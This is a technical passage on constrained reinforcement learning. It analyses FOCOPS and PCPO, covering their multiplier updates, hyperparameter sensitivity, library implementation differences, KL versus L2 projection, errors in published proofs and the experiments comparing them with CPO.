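5. Split the batch into minibatches of 64. On each one, take a gradient step for both critics and one for the policy, leaving out of the policy step any state where KL(π_θ‖π_k) exceeds δ.
6. Repeat for up to ten epochs (passes through the batch), but stop once the average KL divergence over the whole batch exceeds δ.

Each batch allows at most 320 policy steps but only one change to ν. A run of a million robot steps has about 488 batches.

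The published pseudocode contains an error and an ambiguity. The training target for the cost critic adds the reward advantage to the critic's estimate, when it should add the cost advantage. The early-stopping instruction, "break out of inner loop", doesn't specify whether the remaining epochs should still run. Ending the whole update is the sensible reading, since early stopping is meant to keep the new policy inside the trust region.

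The per-state rejection in item 5 is a mask that multiplies a state's gradient by zero. Zhang and colleagues added it because their approximations are accurate only near the old policy. A reviewer for NeurIPS, where the paper was published, found this puzzling because a state whose policy has moved far from π_k may also be far from π*, which would be a reason to train on it more. The mask also removes the KL term, so the state's own data no longer pulls its policy back towards π_k. The policy at that state can return only through training on other states, because they share the same network parameters.

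### Adjusting the cost multiplier

The rule for ν comes from the dual problem, which FOCOPS minimises over ν by gradient descent. As in step one, the dual's derivative with respect to ν is the permitted cost advantage minus that of π*:

(1 − γ)(b − J_C) − E[A_C(s, a)],  with actions from π*.

In the paper's Corollary 2, the last term contains the reward advantage A, which is a misprint for the cost advantage A_C. The proof ends with the correct A_C, but OmniSafe's tutorial repeats the misprint.

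FOCOPS cannot evaluate the last term without π*. Zhang and colleagues assume that π* is close to the old policy, under which the average cost advantage is exactly zero, and they set the term to zero. The constant 1 − γ then merges into the learning rate α, which leaves

ν ← clip(ν − α(b − J_C), 0, ν_max).

ν rises by αe when the old policy's cost exceeds the limit by e, and falls by αe when the cost is below the limit by e. Clipping keeps ν between zero and a cap.

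With the shortcut, the update to ν ignores how the coming policy change will affect cost. Suppose the walker has a cost return of 80 against its limit of 81.89, ν is zero, and every state is like the three-action one. The target for λ = 1.5 then has an expected cost advantage of 0.58, far more than the permitted 0.0189. The exact derivative is about −0.56, so gradient descent would raise ν before the policy changes. The shortened derivative is +0.0189, which leaves ν at zero. Even a policy that stops at a divergence of 0.02 would have an expected cost advantage of about 0.2. Multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) = 100, that adds about 20 to the predicted cost return, bringing it to about 100. The multiplier ν rises only after the next batch, and at α = 0.01 an excess of 18 raises it to just 0.18, compared with 0.53 in the dual solution for this state.

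So the closeness of π* and π_k only weakly justifies dropping the term. FOCOPS keeps a running sum of past excesses, which can settle on a suitable ν over many updates but does not find the right ν for any single update.

### What the practical algorithm amounts to

Multiplying the fitting loss by −λ and dropping the constant turns the minimisation into a maximisation:

maximise E[ (π_θ/π_k)(A − νA_C) ] − λE[ KL(π_θ‖π_k) ]

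This is the Lagrangian from step one, optimized over the network's parameters instead of over all policies. It can be written without π*. In practice, FOCOPS is a Lagrangian method with a fixed KL penalty, a mask on individual states and an early stop. It doesn't have to bring the network to π*, and at the published settings it often can't, because π* can lie well outside the trust region.

The limit b affects the policy update only through ν. FOCOPS has no line search like CPO's, so it never checks the surrogate constraint. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether this might make the method less safe than CPO or PCPO in some environments, since π* satisfies the constraint but the fitted network may not.

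PPO-Lagrangian is the method most similar to FOCOPS. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits each update by clipping the probability ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once an action with a positive advantage has a ratio above 1.2, its term stops contributing to the gradient. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a cost term with weight ν from this objective and adjusts ν by gradient descent, as FOCOPS does. The appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper adds the cost term instead, which would reward cost, but the main text has the right sign. A reviewer noted that, apart from the KL constraint, the gradients of FOCOPS and the Lagrangian baselines might look very similar.

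PPO and FOCOPS differ mainly in how they restrain the step. PPO's clip applies to each recorded action, while the FOCOPS mask applies to the state's whole distribution over actions. The two limits nearly coincide for an action with 50% probability, where a rise to 60% gives a ratio of 1.2 and, with two actions, a divergence of 0.02. For an action with 1% probability, the clip removes the incentive to go above 1.2%, although doubling the probability to 2% gives a divergence of only 0.004. FOCOPS can therefore raise the probability of a rare good action faster. It also applies its KL penalty from the second gradient step onwards, while the clip has no effect until a ratio reaches its bound.

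*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which describes the library of that name, lists FOCOPS under convex optimisation and PPO-Lagrangian under primal–dual methods. That classification follows the derivation, but judged by what its code computes, FOCOPS is a primal–dual method like PPO-Lagrangian.

It is unclear how much the difference matters in practice, because the paper's results conflict. In the main Humanoid results, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 471 and FOCOPS earned 4,530, a ratio of about 0.10. In the sensitivity tests, at the same ν_max of 1, PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.73 of an unconstrained agent's reward on Humanoid and FOCOPS earned 0.87 at its default settings, a ratio of 0.84. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* benchmark, which runs both methods in one codebase for ten million steps, gives results closer to the sensitivity tests,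 with rewards of 6,489 for FOCOPS and 6,624 for PPO-Lagrangian on its Humanoid speed task. The large gap in the main results probably reflects something about those runs.

### Published settings

Zhang and colleagues used one set of values for the six speed-limit tasks and changed several of them for the circle tasks, which come from the CPO paper. FSRL has its own defaults.

| Setting | Speed-limit tasks | Circle tasks | FSRL default |
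|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature λ | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| KL bound δ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Learning rate for ν | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Initial ν and ν_max | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Robot steps per batch | 2,048 | 50,000 | – |
| Minibatch size | 64 | 1,000 | – |
| Epochs | 10 | 10 | – |
| Discount γ | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Policy learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |

In the experiments, the policy and critic learning rates fall linearly to zero over the run, while the learning rate for ν stays constant. Late in training, ν can keep changing while the policy barely does, so the final value of ν is weak evidence of how heavily cost should be penalized.

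The right learning rate α for ν depends on the units of the cost. On the walker, with a rate of 0.01, an excess of 10 raises ν by 0.1 per update. On Safety-Gymnasium's speed tasks, an unconstrained agent can exceed the speed threshold on about 900 steps in 1,000. If the program compares that total with a limit of 25, the same rate raises ν from zero to its cap of 2 in a single update. Changing the cost function, the episode length or the discount will probably require retuning α.

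FSRL's documentation calls λ an inverse temperature, but in the FOCOPS formula a larger λ means a smaller change of policy, so λ is the temperature itself. The two readings give almost the same result at the default of 0.95 but would differ at 5, so the loss in the code is worth checking before moving λ far from the default.

### How sensitive the method is

Zhang and colleagues describe FOCOPS as largely insensitive to λ and ν_max. They report that other values of λ gave rewards 7.4% lower on average than λ = 1.5, and that removing the cap on ν lowered reward by only 0.3%. Their appendix gives the results by task, with reward and cost as fractions of what an unconstrained agent obtained in a million steps.

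| λ | Reward, all six tasks | Reward, Walker2d | Reward, Humanoid | Cost, all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 5.0 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Between λ = 1 and λ = 3 the average reward stays between 0.70 and 0.73, so the claim holds only in that range. At λ = 0.1 the average is 27% below the best, and the walker loses half its reward. The figure of 7.4% looks small because five of the nine alternative values lie between 1 and 3. The best value also varies by task, from 1.0 on HalfCheetah to 4.0 on Swimmer. The average cost hardly changes across the whole range, so a poor λ lowers reward but doesn't cause violations, at least on these tasks.

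The pattern is reversed for the cap. Average reward stays between 0.71 and 0.74 for every ν_max from 1 to infinity, and it is highest at ν_max = 1. But with that cap, the cost reaches 0.61 on HalfCheetah and 0.62 on Swimmer, against a target of 0.50. The cap evidently kept the cost multiplier too low on those two tasks, and the robots earned extra reward by breaking the limit. Raising the cap to 2 reduced the costs to 0.47 and 0.51. A comparison based on reward alone would favour the cap that led to the violations. Since removing the cap barely reduced average reward, a high cap is the safer default.

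The target of 0.50 is only approximate in these tables. On Ant, the cost is about 0.55 at almost every setting, although it is just below the limit in the main results. The agent used for normalising was probably not the one used to set the limits.

A reviewer raised the more basic objection that the tests left out δ. Through the mask and the early stop, δ acts somewhat like an adaptive λ, and it may hide the effect of a badly chosen λ. A simple case shows when this happens. Suppose the policy is a Gaussian of fixed width, ν = 0, and the advantages are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If a linear effect of the action explains a share R² of the variance in the advantages, the KL penalty alone would stop the policy at a divergence of R²/(2λ²). At λ = 1.5, this is below δ = 0.02 only if R² is below 9%. At λ = 0.1, R² would have to be below 0.04%, so in practice δ alone limits the update.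 At λ = 5, the penalty is always sufficient and δ never matters.

The sensitivity results for λ were therefore obtained with δ = 0.02 as a backstop, and they don't show what would happen with a looser δ. Zhang and colleagues also did not report tests of other learning rates for ν. For the circle tasks they doubled δ and reduced λ, which suggests that the two need retuning together on a new problem.

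### How library versions differ from the paper

Ji and colleagues report testing OmniSafe's algorithms to confirm that their results are consistent with the original papers. But the FOCOPS code in OmniSafe (2023) differs from the published algorithm in several ways, and settings do not carry over unchanged between the two.

OmniSafe's largest departure is dividing the combined advantage by 1 + ν. This is equivalent to replacing λ with λ(1 + ν), so the policy moves more cautiously as ν rises. At ν = 2, a temperature λ of 1.5 acts like one of 4.5. In the three-action state with ν = 1, the target probability of pushing hard becomes 0.117 instead of 0.064. The division helps when ν has no cap, because the combined advantage then approaches −A_C as ν grows instead of growing without limit. But it also weakens the correction for a given ν.

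OmniSafe also adds an optional entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, and has separate KL bounds for the mask and the early stop. FSRL separates them too, with a default of 0.02 for both, and clips the norm of the gradient at 0.5. OmniSafe checks the average divergence once per epoch and measures it from the old policy to the new one, the reverse of the paper's order. The reversal makes little difference for small updates. The timing can matter more, since the policy can overshoot δ during an epoch before the check.

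OmniSafe updates the multiplier ν using the logged episode cost, whereas the paper uses a discounted sum. FOCOPS uses the excess of cost over the limit only to move ν, so this difference only changes the effective learning rate, provided the limit is in the same units as the logged cost. OmniSafe also lets the user choose the optimiser for ν. With an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, the size of each change to ν depends much less on the size of the excess than it does under the paper's rule.

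OmniSafe's parameter names are easy to confuse. The explanatory formula in its code uses η for the temperature and λ for the cost multiplier, but the code itself uses `focops_lam` for the temperature and `focops_eta` for the mask's KL bound. A user who follows the formula and changes `focops_eta` to adjust the temperature will change the trust region instead. The tutorial's sample configuration sets `update_iters` to 1, which means one epoch per batch, while the paper uses up to ten.

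It is worth printing the array shapes in any implementation, because a mismatch in this loss raises no error. OmniSafe's loss keeps the divergence as a column with one row per state. If the probability ratios and advantages are flat lists, PyTorch expands the difference into a square table that pairs every state's divergence with every state's advantage. The average of that table still gives a usable gradient, but the mask scales all the advantage terms by the share of states it accepts, instead of removing the terms of the rejected states.

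### Failures and how they look in the logs

The cost return, ν, the average KL divergence, and the epoch at which the update stopped are enough to diagnose most problems, and OmniSafe logs all four. The share of states that the mask excludes is worth adding to the logs.

If training starts from an infeasible policy, the cost is above the limit from the start and ν climbs steadily from zero. This is normal as long as the cost begins to fall. Zhang and colleagues saw this on Swimmer and on Ant's circle task, and the policy became feasible in both. The first updates still optimize almost exclusively for reward because ν is still small. Starting ν above zero shortens this phase.

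A more serious sign of trouble is that ν stays at ν_max while the cost remains above the limit. FOCOPS is then a fixed-penalty method with too small a penalty, and longer training may not help. Raising ν_max is the obvious remedy, but if ν reached it within one or two updates, the cost or the limit may be in the wrong units.

Early stopping can also keep the cost too high, even when ν is high enough. If the update regularly ends in the first epoch, the policy takes only a few steps per batch and wastes much of the data. A lower policy learning rate or a larger λ usually lets more epochs run. A divergence that stays far below δ through all ten epochs suggests that λ is too large or the learning rate too small, though this is expected near the end of a run, when the learning rate approaches zero.

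The two problems can occur together in CUP, which also caps its multiplier and stops early on KL divergence. In *Issues about cup*, GoodEureka, a user of SafePO, another library of safe reinforcement learning code, described a navigation task in which the multiplier quickly reached its cap of 0.2, while early stopping usually allowed only one update in the stage meant to reduce cost. The cost did not fall, and the algorithm behaved much like unconstrained PPO. Raising the cap alone might not have been enough, because a larger multiplier has little effect if the policy can barely change.

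Oscillation appears as regular swings in both cost and ν, and ν peaks after cost does. ν rises for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it is highest just when the cost has returned to the limit and the policy needs no further correction. The cost then drops well below the limit, and ν takes time to fall. On the walker, a cost 10 above the limit raises ν from 0 to 2 in 20 updates, or about 41,000 robot steps. If the cost then settles 2 below the limit, ν needs 100 updates to return to zero. That is a fifth of a million-step run, during which the robot walks more slowly than it has to.

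*CSPO* attributes such swings in primal–dual methods partly to this lag and partly to the shape of the cost function. A given ν overshoots where cost changes steeply with the network's parameters and takes a long time to restore feasibility where cost changes slowly. During violations, CSPO adds a temporary correction scaled by the steepness of the cost. Within FOCOPS, the simplest remedy is a smaller α, though this slows recovery from a real violation. Irregular jumps in ν come instead from the noise in J_C when batches are small. Collecting more episodes per update will steady ν without slowing its response to each batch.

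## PCPO and the choice between KL and L2 projection

FOCOPS combines reward and cost into one target and then fits the network to it. PCPO instead takes the best available step for reward, ignoring cost, and then replaces the resulting intermediate policy with the closest one that meets the cost limit. It has no temperature to tune and carries no cost multiplier from one update to the next, but the user has to choose how to measure distance. Yang and colleagues tested the KL divergence between action distributions and the L2 (straight-line) distance between network parameters. L2 takes less computation and kept to the cost limit better on most of their tasks, but it can lose reward in updates where CPO and the KL version would gain it.

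(A search for PCPO also turns up *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025), a different method with the same abbreviation.)

### Deriving the update

The reward step, Δθ½, is the one TRPO takes:

Δθ½ = t H⁻¹g,  with t = √(2δ/q) and q = gᵀH⁻¹g.

The projection step then solves

minimise ½(Δθ − Δθ½)ᵀL(Δθ − Δθ½)  subject to  e + aᵀΔθ ≤ 0,

where L = H for the KL projection and L = I, the identity matrix, for L2. If Δθ½ already meets the linearised limit, the projection leaves it alone. Otherwise, put a price μ on the constraint and set the derivative to zero:

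L(Δθ − Δθ½) + μa = 0,  so  Δθ = Δθ½ − μL⁻¹a.

The closest permitted point lies exactly on the limit, so e + aᵀΔθ = 0, which gives μ = (e + aᵀΔθ½) / (aᵀL⁻¹a). The whole update is then one formula:

Δθ = t H⁻¹g − max( 0, (t aᵀH⁻¹g + e) / (aᵀL⁻¹a) ) L⁻¹a

Both versions of PCPO are second-order, because the reward step needs H⁻¹g with either projection. The L2 projection saves only the second conjugate gradient run that the KL projection needs to compute H⁻¹a.

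The projection always has a solution if a is not zero, because some change of the parameters will meet a single linear limit. PCPO therefore needs no separate recovery step. Yang and colleagues also leave out the line search. On their project page, *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO)*, they present this as an advantage over earlier methods that approach the limit slowly.

The scale of a is worth checking when coding from the paper. The projection problem in the main text and the definition of a both omit the factor 1/(1 − γ) in front of the expected cost advantage, although the proofs include it. The factor cancels only when e is zero. At the discount of 0.995 that Yang and colleagues used for their robot tasks, it equals 200. Without it, a reward step that would raise the cost return by 10 appears to raise it by 0.05, so the projection starts too late. Once the policy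 breaks the limit, the correction for the excess is 200 times too large.

When there are several costs, Yang and colleagues suggest projecting onto each limit in turn. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) introduces SPACE, which extends PCPO with an extra projection towards a given baseline policy. Instead of applying the two corrections in turn, SPACE subtracts both from the same intermediate policy. This saves computation, but if the two limits have nearly the same gradient, the update makes nearly the same correction twice.

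### PCPO and CPO differ in one number

With r = gᵀH⁻¹a and s = aᵀH⁻¹a as before, the KL version of the update can be rearranged, whenever the projection is active, into

Δθ = t ( H⁻¹g − (r/s) H⁻¹a ) − (e/s) H⁻¹a.

The first part changes reward without changing the predicted cost, and the second part removes the excess cost. CPO's step has the same form when both of its constraints bind, except that t is √( (2δ − e²/s) / (q − r²/s) ) instead of √(2δ/q). CPO therefore makes the correction and uses the rest of the trust region to improve reward, whereas PCPO fixes t before computing the size of the correction.

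We can see the difference in the simplified walker from the CPO example, where H = diag(4, 1), g = (8, 2), a = (4, 0) and δ = 0.01.

| Excess e | Reward change, CPO | Reward change, PCPO | Cost change, CPO | Cost change, PCPO | KL of PCPO's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.63 | +0.63 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.010 |
| −0.1 | +0.46 | +0.33 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.003 |
| +0.1 | +0.06 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.003 |
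| +0.5 | −0.57 | −0.87 | −0.28 | −0.50 | 0.033 |

Near the limit, PCPO takes a shorter step than CPO and gains less reward. Shorter steps also keep the approximations more accurate, which may be one reason why PCPO exceeded the limit less often in the PCPO paper's tests. When the policy exceeds the limit by 0.5, PCPO returns to the limit in one update, while CPO removes little more than half the excess. To do this, PCPO leaves the trust region, with a divergence more than three times δ.

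When e is zero, the KL version achieves a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of CPO's first-order gain, where ρ = r/√(qs) is the cosine of the angle between the reward and cost gradients under the inner product defined by H⁻¹. If the two gradients conflict strongly, ρ is close to 1 and PCPO achieves very little of that gain.

The walker's two projections give identical steps because a lies along one of the axes of H. In general, they agree when a is an eigenvector of H, so that multiplying a by H changes its length but not its direction. This condition need not hold for a neural network.

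### An update where the projections disagree

Suppose H = diag(0.01, 1), the reward gradient is g = (0.5, 1), the cost gradient is a = (1, 1), the excess is zero and δ = 0.01. A unit change in the first parameter produces a hundredth of the divergence produced by a unit change in the second, so the reward step moves far along the first parameter.

Multiplying the gradients by H⁻¹ gives H⁻¹g = (50, 1) and H⁻¹a = (100, 1), so q = 26, r = 51, s = 101 and t = 0.0277. The reward step is (1.387, 0.028), which would raise the cost by 1.414. Each projection must remove this increase. The KL projection subtracts 0.0140 × (100, 1), almost all of it from the first parameter, while the L2 projection subtracts 0.707 × (1, 1), the same amount from each parameter.

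| Update | Δθ | Reward change | Cost change | KL from old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward step alone | (1.387, 0.028) | +0.721 | +1.414 | 0.0100 |
| CPO | (−0.141, 0.141) | +0.070 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| PCPO with KL | (−0.014, 0.014) | +0.007 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| PCPO with L2 | (0.680, −0.680) | −0.340 | 0 | 0.2332 |

CPO and both versions of PCPO meet the linearised limit exactly. The KL version moves in CPO's direction but only a tenth as far, since ρ is 0.995. The L2 version moves the opposite way, loses reward, and ends at 23 times the permitted divergence.

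The loss arises because the reward step and the projection measure distance differently. The reward step moves far along the first parameter because H gives changes in that parameter little weight. The L2 projection weights both parameters equally, so half of its correction comes from the second. Reducing the cost by one unit loses 0.5 of reward through the first parameter and 1 through the second. The L2 projection therefore loses 0.75 of reward per unit of cost removed, or 1.06 for 1.414 units, which is more than the 0.72 gained in the reward step. The KL projection loses 0.505 per unit.

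A smaller δ doesn't help, because when e = 0 every term of the update is proportional to √δ, so the step shrinks but keeps its direction. At δ = 0.0001, the value used in the PCPO experiments, the L2 step still loses 0.034 in reward, and its divergence is 23 times the permitted value. A line search can bring the divergence down to δ by shortening the step, but every shortened step also loses reward.

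Damping helps somewhat because it makes the two measures more alike. With FSRL's default damping of 0.1, the L2 step has a divergence of about 0.0105 and loses 0.07.

L2 projection can work well when the reward step uses the same metric. If the reward step is a plain gradient step, scaled to a divergence of 0.01, the combined update gains 0.018. This is more than PCPO with KL projection gains here, and the update doesn't require solving a linear system with H.

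The mismatch also explains how the L2 step leaves the trust region. Projecting the intermediate policy onto a convex set that contains the old policy never moves it farther from the old policy, but this holds only for the distance that the projection uses. The L2 projection shortens the step from 1.39 to 0.96 in L2 distance, while the KL divergence rises from 0.01 to 0.23. By the same argument, a KL-projected update from a feasible policy stays within δ to second order, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) repeats this argument for its own KL-projected update. For this reason, PCPO's worst-case bounds cover only the KL projection.

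### Older work on mismatched projections

The problem is much older than PCPO. In *Projected Newton Methods for Optimization Problems with Simple Constraints*, Bertsekas (1982) considered minimising a function of variables that cannot be negative. The method multiplies the gradient by a scaling matrix, takes a step, and sets any negative variable to zero, which is an ordinary L2 projection. He gave an example in which no step size lowers the objective, just as no δ fixes the L2 update above.

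The remedy was to restrict the scaling matrix so that it does not mix a variable with the others if that variable is at zero and a gradient step would make it negative. Every sufficiently short step then lowers the objective, unless the point is already critical. In PCPO's terms, the restriction makes the direction of each such constraint an eigenvector of the scaling matrix, which is the same condition under which the KL and L2 projections agree.

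Gafni and Bertsekas named and justified this family of methods in *Two Metric Projection*. The methods use a simple distance to make the projection easy to compute and a second distance, based on curvature, to converge fast. Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.252 Nonlinear Programming* recommend them for bounds, simplexes and products of simple sets. On these sets, projecting with the curvature-based distance can require solving a quadratic programme at every step. PCPO with one cost has a single linear constraint, so this projection can already be computed with a formula. Using two distances therefore saves much less computation than in the problems for which Bertsekas designed the method.

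Thomas, Dabney and colleagues (2013) brought the question to reinforcement learning in *Projected Natural Actor-Critic*, seven years before PCPO. They showed that following the natural gradient, H⁻¹g, is a case of mirror descent, and that the standard way to add constraints to mirror descent produces a projection measured by H. They also proved that, with this projection, the method has the same fixed points as ordinary projected gradient descent, so it stays at an optimum once it gets there. A natural-gradient method that uses L2 projection instead can leave the optimum.

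Thomas and colleagues give a two-variable example that minimises x₁² + 0.01x₂² − 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂, with both variables non-negative and a sum of at most 1. The best point is about (0.06, 0.94). The matched method and plain projected gradient descent both found it in 1,000 iterations, while the natural gradient with L2 projection moved away from it. According to the formulas, the mismatched method settles at (0, 1), where the objective is −0.0900 instead of −0.0936. The difference is small here, but they point out that if the permitted set were just the segment between those two points, the mismatched method would settle on the worst point in it.

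They also tested a simulated human arm with two joints and six electrically stimulated muscles, limiting certain controller gains to protect the shoulder. Over ten trials of a million episodes each, L2 projection ended with a lower average return than the matched projection. Their permitted set was a fixed region of parameters known in advance, but PCPO has to estimate its limit from noisy data at every update, and this can change which projection works better.

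### Where each version stops

Theorem 4.1 of the PCPO paper describes the policies at which each version comes to rest. Yang and colleagues state it for the negative of the reward, so their g points the opposite way from the g in the update formula, and in the theorem g is opposite to a. With g as the reward gradient, a policy on the limit is stationary when, for some α ≥ 0,

g = αa  (KL)    or    H⁻¹g = αa  (L2).

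The KL condition is the ordinary first-order condition for a constrained maximum. When the reward and cost gradients point the same way, no small change can raise reward without raising cost, and α is the reward gained per unit of added cost. The condition rightly omits the matrix H, since the best policy does not depend on how the algorithm measures its steps.

The L2 condition is equivalent to g = αHa. In the two-parameter example, Ha = (0.01, 1). If the reward gradient were also (0.01, 1), the L2 version would not move, although a step of (−0.1, 0.1) would add 0.099 of reward without raising the predicted cost. If the reward gradient were (1, 1), the first-order condition for an optimum would hold and the KL version would not move, but the L2 version would move by (0.697, −0.697), producing a divergence of 0.245.

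Yang and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of stationary point by maximising 5x₁² − x₂² subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, but their example gives no reason to expect better solutions from L2. They report that, starting from (0.5, −2), the KL version converges to a local optimum while the L2 version goes to infinity, where the reward is unbounded. They name three points on the boundary where the KL update is zero: (0.75, −1.75), (0.25, −1.25) and (−0.25, −0.75). However, the reward gradient, (10x₁, −2x₂), is parallel to the constraint gradient, (1, 1), only at the second. That point isn't a local optimum either. The reward along the boundary is 4x₁² − 2x₁ − 1, which has its minimum at x₁ = 0.25, so moving either way along the boundary improves the reward. Yang and colleagues also warn that L2 won't always find the better optimum.

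### The error in the L2 guarantee

Theorem 4.1 also bounds how much each update changes the objective. Write M for the constant that limits how fast the gradient can change (the paper calls it L) and t for the scale of the reward step (the paper's η). For the L2 projection, the theorem states that if the largest singular value of H is at most 1, the negative reward f changes by at most

(M/2 − 1/t) ‖Δθ‖².

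The two-parameter example meets the condition because the largest singular value of H is exactly 1. If the reward is linear, M is zero, and the bound requires the reward to rise by at least ‖Δθ‖²/t = 0.923/0.0277 ≈ 33.3, but the reward falls by 0.34.

The error is in one step of the proof, which anyone can check by hand. The proof needs gᵀΔθ ≤ gᵀH⁻¹Δθ. With the paper's sign, g = (−0.5, −1) and H⁻¹g = (−50, −1), and the L2 step is Δθ = (0.680, −0.680). So

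gᵀΔθ = −0.34 + 0.68 = +0.34

gᵀH⁻¹Δθ = −33.98 + 0.68 = −33.30

and the inequality fails. To justify it, Yang and colleagues split H⁻¹ into its separate directions, each with its own weight 1/σ, where σ is a singular value of H. They then drop the vectors that pick out each direction's share of gᵀΔθ, as though every direction contributed the whole of it. In fact the contributions can have opposite signs, as they do here, and multiplying one of them by 100 changes the sign of the sum.

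The condition on the singular values also gives the reverse of the inequality the proof needs. When a step improves the reward, singular values below 1 make gᵀH⁻¹Δθ more negative than gᵀΔθ. For example, with a single parameter, H = 0.25, a reward gradient of 1, δ = 0.01 and no active limit, the step and the gain in reward are both 0.283, but the bound requires a gain of at least 1.13.

Yang and colleagues use this bound to derive a practical rule that L2 projection improves the objective only if the condition number of H (its largest singular value divided by its smallest) is below 2‖g‖²/(M²δ). The derivation contains a second error. It replaces the largest singular value of H⁻¹ with the smallest singular value of H, but the two are reciprocals. With this corrected, the argument shows only that the smallest singular value of H is below 2‖g‖²/(M²δ), which puts no upper limit on the condition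 number. For a linear reward, the published rule allows any condition number, yet L2 projection still loses reward in the example.

The KL half of the theorem still holds. If the old policy is feasible, the update gains at least ΔθᵀHΔθ/t − (M/2)‖Δθ‖². In the example with a linear reward, this bound is 0.007, which equals the actual gain. The gain is guaranteed to be positive only if the smallest singular value of H exceeds Mt/2, which is hard to satisfy in a network where some parameters hardly affect behaviour.

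The SPACE paper states a stronger result for both projections, that some choice of step sizes improves the objective at every step until the policy is nearly stationary. For L2, "stationary" again has the modified meaning, so even a correct proof would not show that the policy approaches a constrained optimum. The same example also contradicts the L2 half of this result. With a linear reward and a baseline region wide enough to have no effect, every positive step size lowers the reward, although the policy is not stationary in either sense.

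### The experiments against CPO

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four kinds of task. Circle and gather come from the CPO paper, and each has a version with a simple point-like robot and one with Ant. In circle, the robot runs in a circle inside a safe strip. In gather, it collects green apples while limiting the number of red ones. In grid, the agent controls traffic lights and must not keep any light red for more than seven seconds. In bottleneck, it steers a set of autonomous vehicles through a merge without holding up human drivers for more than ten seconds. Each combination had five runs.

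| Task | State and action variables | Policy parameters | Steps per update | Full-length episodes per update | Cost limit | Did L2 break the limit less than KL? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point circle | 9 and 2 | 2,800 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 5 | No |
| Point gather | 9 and 2 | 2,800 | 50,000 | 3,333 | 0.1 | No |
| Ant circle | 32 and 8 | 4,500 | 100,000 | 200 | 10 | Yes |
| Ant gather | 32 and 8 | 4,500 | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2 | Yes |
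| Grid | 156 and 4 | 2,900 | 10,000 | 25 | 0 | Yes |
| Bottleneck | 141 and 20 | 8,900 | 25,000 | 50 | 0 | Yes |

(The parameter counts follow from the published layer sizes, leaving out the outputs for the variance. The episode counts are the batch size divided by the episode length.)

PCPO was the only method in the comparison that learned to meet the limit on every task. At equal reward, it accumulated 66 times less violation than CPO on point circle and 15 times less on point gather. It had 85% less violation on grid and 5.4 times less on bottleneck. Yang and colleagues report an average of 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward across the tasks.

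The choice of δ probably accounts for part of this. Every method used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the common value, and a small δ slows CPO's recovery. In the walker example, CPO would take about 18 updates at this δ to remove an excess of 0.5. PCPO would still remove it in one, with a divergence of 0.031, which is over 300 times δ. Using the same δ therefore doesn't hold both methods to the same change of policy when the cost limit is broken. Yang and colleagues also ran CPO without the learned safety margin that Achiam and colleagues had added to the cost.

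A separate test removed CPO's line search at δ = 0.01. CPO then met the limit slightly sooner, but its reward varied much more, especially on point circle. Yang and colleagues suspect that the line search matters less at a smaller δ, though they did not report a test of this.

Yang and colleagues also tested a harder version of the tasks, with the limit set to zero and a smaller safe area. CPO needed more recovery steps, and PCPO again did better on both reward and cost. Only the KL version of PCPO met the limit with the highest reward. The L2 version had widely varying cost on point circle and settled at a poor reward on point gather. They attribute this to a cost correction that undid the reward step, as happens in the two-parameter example.

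They also cut the batch to 1% of its original size, or 500 steps per update. Reward and cost fluctuated more, but PCPO stayed ahead of CPO. A batch of 500 steps still holds 10 full episodes of point circle or 33 of point gather. The batches in Zhang and colleagues' speed-limit tasks can hold as few as two full episodes, so this test is weak evidence of how PCPO performs on long locomotion tasks.

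### Why L2 sometimes keeps the limit better

Under the ordinary settings, the L2 version accumulated fewer violations than the KL version on four of the six tasks. The L2 version's reward fluctuated on point circle and both Ant tasks, while the KL version's reward rose more steadily on every task. L2's final reward was higher on Ant circle, after about 2,250 updates, and lower on point gather, so neither version was consistently ahead.

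Yang and colleagues attribute L2's better results on cost to a poorly estimated Fisher matrix in high-dimensional policy spaces. The number of parameters cannot be the whole reason, because the grid network is hardly larger than the ones for the point robot. The amount of data separates the tasks just as well, since KL did better with 1,000 or more episodes per update and L2 with 200 or fewer.

A noisy cost gradient would produce this pattern. If H is still diag(0.01, 1) and only the second parameter affects cost, the true cost gradient might be (0, 1) and a noisy estimate of it (0.1, 1). To remove one unit of cost, the KL projection moves the parameters by (−5, −0.5), mostly along a direction that has no effect on cost, so the true cost falls by only half a unit. The L2 projection moves them by (−0.10, −0.99), and the true cost falls by 0.99. H⁻¹ magnifies errors in the directions that hardly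 change behaviour, and the L2 projection does not. No published test isolates this effect. The 1% batches would have been a natural test, but Yang and colleagues do not report which projection did better on them.

On the grid task, the KL version broke the limit more often than unconstrained TRPO. Yang and colleagues traced this to the conjugate gradient method, which needs more iterations to compute H⁻¹a accurately when the Fisher matrix H is ill-conditioned, as it was here. They had used 10 iterations throughout. With 20, the error in H⁻¹a was smaller and the policy kept to the limit better.

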